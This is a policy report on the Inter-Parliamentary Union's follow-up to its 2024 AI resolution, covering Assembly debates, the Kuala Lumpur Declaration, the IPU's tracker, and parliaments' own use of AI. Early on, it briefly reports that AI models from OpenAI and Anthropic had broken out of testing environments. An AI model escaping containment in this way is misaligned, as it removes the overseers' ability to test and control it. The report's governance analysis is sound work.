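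In a motion that the IPU (2026) published in April, the Committee wrote that its resolution had given parliaments and the IPU a mandate to act "across all dimensions of AI governance". This is wrong as a description of the resolution's 25 paragraphs. It makes more sense as a political claim that the IPU may now take up subjects its members left out in 2024.

The IPU did so a few months later, when the subject was much more prominent. On 14 September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, published an open letter on the existential risks of the race towards more powerful AI. He called voluntary self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently announced that their models had broken out of testing environments.

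On 29 September the IPU published an op-ed titled "AI urgently requires democratic leadership". It also released an issue brief in 2026, "Democratic control of artificial intelligence: The role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks". On its *Artificial intelligence* page, the IPU describes the brief as a set of practical steps lawmakers can take to strengthen democratic accountability and international cooperation and support public safety. The page also lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks legislators need to address.

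The IPU set out its reasoning more fully when it announced a webinar for autumn 2026. The announcement, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, lists four areas of concern from independent expert assessments:

- AI that can carry out cyberattacks, including attacks that endanger the command and control of nuclear weapons
- AI that helps people without expertise develop biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democratic processes
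- the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

The announcement also describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its supporters want a binding international agreement and categorical bans on building AI systems to do certain things or using them for certain purposes. The IPU did not propose its own list of prohibitions in the announcement. It argued that the limit of acceptable risk depends on what a society is willing to accept, so elected representatives must help set it. It wanted parliaments to build agreement across political and regional divides, involve the public and press for urgent action at home and internationally.

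This is a good argument for involving parliaments, but they would still need technical help. Legislators can ban the release of any model that gives real help with biological weapons, but to enforce the ban, someone must be able to access and test the model before its release. Most parliaments also have no leading AI developer within their jurisdiction, so a national ban would do little to stop a company elsewhere from building such a model.

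The choice of webinar speakers partly addressed the problem of jurisdiction. One was Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who co-sponsored a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, although Congress does not belong to the IPU. Another was Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament. The IPU presented the webinar as a follow-up to the 2024 resolution, and so treated extreme risks as part of its mandate.

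### The IPU at the Global Dialogue

The last two paragraphs of the resolution give the IPU tasks beyond the advocacy it shares with parliaments under paragraph 19. Under paragraph 25, the IPU and parliaments should keep responsible AI as a critical goal of their work, which the IPU can show through its events and publications. Paragraph 24 invites the IPU to "explore modalities" for giving parliaments a say in multilateral work on AI. The main opportunity for this came with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum for governments and others.

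At the launch in New York on 25 September 2025, IPU Secretary General Chungong asked for parliaments to be included and offered the IPU's help in bringing them in. He said parliamentarians are not technical experts, but they make the laws and have to balance competing interests in society (Chungong, 2025, *Contribution à la réunion informelle multipartite de haut niveau*). He cited precedents such as the two parliamentarians on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and the parliamentary track of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy. The IPU organized its own session on AI regulation at that forum, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments*.

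The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The IPU co-hosted a side event there on parliamentary oversight, which matched the Dialogue's theme of transparency, accountability and human oversight (IPU, 2026). Panellists argued that parliaments routinely ask who decides, who benefits, who is harmed and who is accountable, and that technical experts should not settle these questions alone. That week the IPU also held a panel on national AI strategies at the AI for Good Global Summit and took part in the WSIS Forum, both UN technology meetings.

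The IPU held joint events with UNDP and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA) from 6 to 10 July, according to the CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026). Participants repeatedly complained that parliaments, particularly in developing countries, lacked the expertise to question governments and companies about AI.

The IPU exaggerated when it headlined its account of a side event "IPU brings parliaments into the heart of global AI talks". Neither the IPU nor the CPA reported that parliaments had gained a formal role in the Dialogue or changed anything governments agreed there. But paragraph 24 asks the IPU only to explore ways of contributing, and it has done that.

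## What have parliaments done since?

The Committee returned to the 2024 resolution on 8 April 2025, six months after its adoption, at the 150th Assembly in Tashkent. The concept note, the IPU's *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025), scheduled an hour each that morning for what parliaments had done, international cooperation and parliaments' own use of AI.

### The debate in Tashkent

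Delegations from 129 member parliaments attended the Assembly, but only nine used the first hour to report on their countries, according to the IPU's summary records (2025). Some of the measures they reported were much older than the resolution. The Saudi delegate listed laws from 2007 and by-laws from 2018, and India's delegate cited a technology programme from 2018.

Other delegates described work that had barely begun. Thailand's delegate said a committee of the House of Representatives had recommended specialized units to regulate AI. When the Committee's President, D. O'Neill of Australia, asked how these units were doing, the delegate replied that parliament was still considering legislation.

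Neema Lugangira, one of the two co-rapporteurs, argued for global minimum standards. AI companies obey the rules of the Global North, where most of them are based, but face no similar rules in the Global South, so their products protect some citizens better than others. She pointed to mining as an industry with such standards, but O'Neill thought they could be hard to develop for AI.

The two outside experts disagreed about what parliaments needed most. A. Saebi of the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wanted bans on predictive policing and social scoring, and urged states to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. P. Chetty of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, replied that there were already plenty of principles and accords, and that the hard part was turning them into working rules that fit local conditions.

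Cambodia's C. Ngy proposed that the Committee issue a statement on digital governance, and nobody objected. Lugangira wanted AI on the agenda of every Assembly. Neither idea led to quick action. The table of contents in the IPU's records of the October 2025 Assembly (IPU, 2025) lists no separate AI item for the Committee, which spent that session mainly on illegal international adoption.

### Kuala Lumpur, Istanbul and Arusha

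The next substantial text was the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), which makes 13 recommendations for carrying out the 2024 resolution. More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries agreed it at a conference in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025. The IPU organized the conference with Malaysia's parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the UN Development Programme. The Declaration has less formal standing than the resolution because the IPU Assembly did not vote on it, but it is more useful as a list of tasks.

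The Declaration also fills two of the resolution's gaps, on elections and on oversight of governments. It recommends that parliaments bring political parties together to agree rules on AI in campaigns, fake images of politicians and disinformation. Speakers at the conference had described AI-generated campaign material in Ireland, the Netherlands and the United States, according to the Parliament of Kenya. On oversight, the Declaration recommends bodies with a mandate to scrutinize AI. It also recommends that parliaments hold governments to account for progress on national AI strategies.

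Other recommendations cover training, reviews of data protection and anti-discrimination law, and inquiries into gender bias. The most ambitious is for parliaments to design a shared AI platform to help with scrutiny, drafting and constituents' cases. Legislatures with different data laws, some of them in rival states, would have to trust a common system.

Unlike the resolution, the Declaration set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for parliaments to send progress updates and 1 August for the organizers to publish a status report. The first substantive exchange among parliaments after Kuala Lumpur was an IPU webinar on oversight, committees and technical expertise, according to Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI*.

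On 18 April 2026, at the 152nd Assembly in Istanbul, the Committee adopted a motion, the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). It makes four requests of member parliaments:

- carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, starting with whatever is most urgent at home
- choose parliamentarians and staff to take part in exchanges on AI policy and stay in contact with the IPU's secretariat
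- take part in regional and international work on AI governance
- give members and staff independent expertise and continuous training, and use AI tools responsibly

Choosing contacts is the easiest of these to check, and it could help the IPU most, because the IPU relies on parliaments to tell it what they are doing. The motion also describes gender-based violence through technology as a core issue of AI governance. The 2024 resolution gave the subject less weight, covering it in one of 25 paragraphs.

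The 153rd Assembly met in Arusha, Tanzania, from 5 to 9 October 2026. On the IPU's agenda, the Committee had a different subject, a resolution on the rights of people with disabilities. Lawmakers adopted it, according to BGIPU's *Human Rights* page. AI came up in the general debate. Japan's House of Representatives (衆議院), in *第１５３回ＩＰＵ（列国議会同盟）会議* (2026), reported that its delegate Tatsuya Ito had said that deciding what kind of society to aim for will remain a task for humans. On 6 October, the IPU published a call for parliaments to do more to protect children's rights in the age of AI. It has also issued a guide on the subject.

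### What the IPU tracker counts

The IPU's main evidence of national activity is its tracker, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which it began compiling in February 2025 and updates monthly with information from parliaments. The tracker counts bills, laws, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions, so a country can be included for holding only a seminar.

The tracker covered 37 countries in June 2025, according to the IPU's conference report *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*. It reached 57 late that year and 68 in the update of 25 May 2026. Part of this growth may come from the IPU learning about older work rather than from more parliaments taking up AI, because the tracker includes actions regardless of when they began. Germany's entry, for example, opens with a committee of inquiry that began in 2018. The total also cannot fall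 unless the IPU removes a country, so it doesn't show whether any parliaments have lost interest.

In its April motion, the Committee said "more than 60 parliaments" had taken significant action. That count is generous if it is based on the tracker. Algeria's entry consists of a cybercrime law from April 2024, a draft AI bill not yet before parliament and a seminar. Much of China's entry concerns the government's annual work report, and the IPU notes there that China's main rules on generative AI are administrative measures, not a law passed by the legislature.

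Even so, the entries are detailed enough to show that parliaments have approached the same problems differently. South Korea passed a framework law in December 2024 that sets transparency and safety standards for high-impact and generative AI, with administrative penalties for companies that fail to disclose or label its use. Japan's milder law, in force since June 2025, lets the government investigate misuse, name companies and recommend corrections. Both countries could say they have adopted a legal framework, as paragraph 4 of the resolution calls for.

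Ireland's parliament set up a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence in May 2025. After public hearings with experts, businesses and the responsible minister, the committee published an interim report in December. It recommended compulsory impact assessments for high-risk algorithms and more money for human rights bodies. Paragraphs 9 and 14 of the resolution deal with similar subjects. The committee's recommendations will take effect only if the government or parliament acts on them.

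Intimate deepfakes allow a more exact comparison, because paragraph 10 covers both making and distributing them. In February 2026 Jamaica's House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent. Some members worried that it did not mention AI, but the House preferred wording that applies to any technology. The new offence covers publishing the images but not making them, so it meets half of the request. An Irish bill of January 2026 would also prohibit creating such images. In Austria, a parliamentary committee has discussed a resolution asking the government to do the same.

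### Did the resolution cause any of this?

Linda Reynolds of Australia was one of two delegates in Tashkent who credited the resolution with a specific effect. She said she had launched an inquiry into how federal agencies use AI and had applied many of the resolution's principles. The inquiry found that agencies used AI inconsistently and raised concerns about accountability, including in programmes that pay citizens or collect money from them. But according to the tracker, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit began the inquiry in September 2024, a month before the Assembly adopted the resolution.

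The resolution therefore cannot have prompted the inquiry, but it may have influenced the inquiry's final report of February 2025, which recommended a parliamentary committee to oversee AI. Reynolds could also have been thinking of the co-rapporteurs' draft, which member parliaments had received in July.

S. Ouedraogo of Burkina Faso made the stronger claim that the resolution's adoption had "sparked a debate" in his parliament. The dates fit his claim, as the tracker records a formal question on AI in the Transitional Legislative Assembly in March 2025, after which the responsible minister had to explain the country's progress and problems. Ouedraogo also said that the national digital strategy dated from after the resolution, but that does not show that the resolution led to it. His account is the best available evidence that the resolution had an effect, but he was a delegate addressing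 the organization that wrote it. The tracker's entries for Burkina Faso, Australia and Ireland do not mention the resolution.

In other countries, AI legislation is easier to trace to sources other than the resolution. European parliaments have the EU AI Act to implement, and according to the IPU the Act also influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. Brazil's main bill dates from 2023, before the resolution, and follows the EU's risk-based approach. South Korea passed its law only two months after the resolution, too soon for the resolution to have influenced the drafting much.

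National legislation may sometimes have influenced the resolution. Bahrain's upper house approved an AI law of 38 articles in April 2024, and Bahrain then supplied the wording for four of the resolution's paragraphs. Romania proposed the paragraph on specialized parliamentary bodies and, according to the IPU, had proposed an AI committee of its own by July 2026. Romanian legislators may have been acting on the resolution or pursuing the same idea at home and abroad.

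There is better evidence that the resolution shaped the IPU's own advice. In its 2025 conference report, the IPU includes recommendations that it says build on the resolution's operative paragraphs. One is for "clear, universal, non-negotiable regulatory boundaries" for AI systems that threaten democracy, safety or rights. Nothing in the 25 paragraphs is that strict. The recommendation's wording is nearly identical to Saebi's call in Tashkent for clear, universal and non-negotiable red lines, so it probably came from the follow-up debate.

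The IPU could in principle settle some of these questions through its annual reporting exercise, which covers members' duty under the Statutes to act on its resolutions. Its Assemblies also have an accountability segment on the subject. In 2025, 38 parliaments, about a fifth of the membership, were due to report, and 29 did. That is a respectable response for a duty that carries no penalty, but the exercise leaves out most parliaments in any one year. It also covers IPU decisions in general. If a parliament reports an AI law, that shows it has acted but doesn't show that the resolution made a difference. Better evidence would be a domestic bill, committee report or speech that cites the resolution as a reason.

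### Parliaments as users of AI

The resolution mainly concerns public policy. The IPU published separate *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*, on parliaments' internal work, in December 2024, two months after the resolution. Parliaments developed them jointly through the IPU's Centre for Innovation in Parliament, which connects the technical staff who lead such work. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, issued guidelines with almost the same title that year.

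The IPU's Guidelines treat AI as a change to the whole institution that needs leadership from the top, not just an IT purchase. They set out five groups of principles: privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, and human autonomy and oversight. They advise parliaments to use AI to assist human decisions, not replace them, and to begin with small pilot projects with clear benefits and manageable risks.

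Andy Williamson, a researcher at the Centre, explained the main risks to the Committee in Tashkent. AI systems produce false information, so users have to check their output. Many commercial tools process data on outside servers, which may expose confidential material. Members also have to decide whether to tell constituents that AI helped write a reply.

A companion document, *Use cases for AI in parliaments*, gives practical examples. One is transcribing debates, which parliaments in Canada, Estonia and Italy already use AI to do. Software drafts a transcript from the recording, and a person corrects it before publication. A Swedish delegate put the accuracy of Estonia's tool at 90%. If that means nine words in ten are correct, the draft of a one-hour debate of about 8,000 words would contain some 800 errors, and a single missing "not" can reverse a member's position.

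Under the Guidelines, it would make sense for a parliament to start with a few public meetings and compare the corrected drafts with its existing records. Editors would check names, numbers and speakers against the recording, and one editor would be responsible for the final text. The parliament would not use any outside service for closed meetings unless it had approved that service. This work suits AI well because editors can check the drafts against the recording.

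Members' own use of AI is often harder to check. S. Al Sheibani of Oman told the Committee that she used ChatGPT and DeepSeek to review laws, compare them with foreign practice and test whether an article was logical. She was not sure whether parliaments allowed this. The Canadian senator who was chairing recalled a lawyer who had nearly lost his licence after ChatGPT invented court judgments for his case. M. Karakaya of Türkiye concluded that parliamentarians should not use AI for anything they could not check.

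The IPU has also developed a Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments, which helps parliaments track their progress and compare experiences in shared terms. It is probably the new tool for parliaments' AI work that the IPU (2025) announced at the Kuala Lumpur conference. Officials from 17 parliaments discussed AI maturity in The Hague in June 2025 and argued that projects should begin with a parliamentary problem rather than a technology.

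Some of this work began independently of the resolution and the Guidelines. Sarah Davies's *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (2026) updates a six-point plan she first presented to the heads of parliamentary administrations in 2023, before either existed. The plan begins with the questions of who in a parliament is talking to whom about AI, and whether the conversation involves only the digital staff.

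### Faster adoption than rules

The share of parliaments using AI rose from 10% in 2020 to 29% in 2024, according to the IPU's World e-Parliament Reports. *Implementing AI in parliaments*, the IPU's account of a May 2026 meeting in Rome, gives a figure of 88% from preliminary data for the 2026 edition. The final report, published in November, draws on 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries and two supranational parliaments. The similarly sized 2024 survey covered 115 chambers in 86 countries.

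A change in the sample is unlikely to explain a rise this large, but part of the rise may come from people becoming better at recognizing AI. Williamson described a parliament whose members mostly denied using AI tools until a check of its web traffic showed that they did. "Using AI" can mean anything from one transcription pilot to daily use across the institution.

Officials from 23 parliaments attended the Rome meeting, and the IPU's meeting summary describes much of the AI use in parliaments as informal, undeclared and ungoverned. Staff and members use tools that their parliament has not approved, which the IPU calls "shadow AI". Rey (2026) reports in *From Shadow to Institutional AI* that the participants saw this less as a problem than as a sign that the official tools do not meet people's needs. That diagnosis is useful, but anyone who pastes a confidential draft bill into a public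 chatbot still sends it outside parliament, whatever their motive.

Some institutions have reacted by restricting AI tools. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Its IT department could not guarantee the safety of writing assistants and summarizers that send data off the device. Switching them off stops that transfer, but people who relied on them may turn to their own phones unless the parliament offers a safe replacement.

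The 2026 report recommends that parliaments put governance first, then data, then technology. For AI, governance means a policy on permitted uses, human review of the output, and records of how people use the tools. Beatriz Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, reports that Unathi Thosago, the chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, objects to this order and wants to work on all three at once. Rey agrees, partly because AI can help to digitize and label old records. The preliminary figures also support Thosago's approach, because if 88% of parliaments already use AI, few can still write the rules before adopting it.

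Rey's other criticism is that the report assigns responsibility for AI mostly to staff and does not consider whether elected members should answer for how their parliament uses it. The report acknowledges that accountability "remains largely unaddressed". Parliaments are public bodies, and paragraph 5 of the 2024 resolution calls for public bodies that use AI to be accountable.
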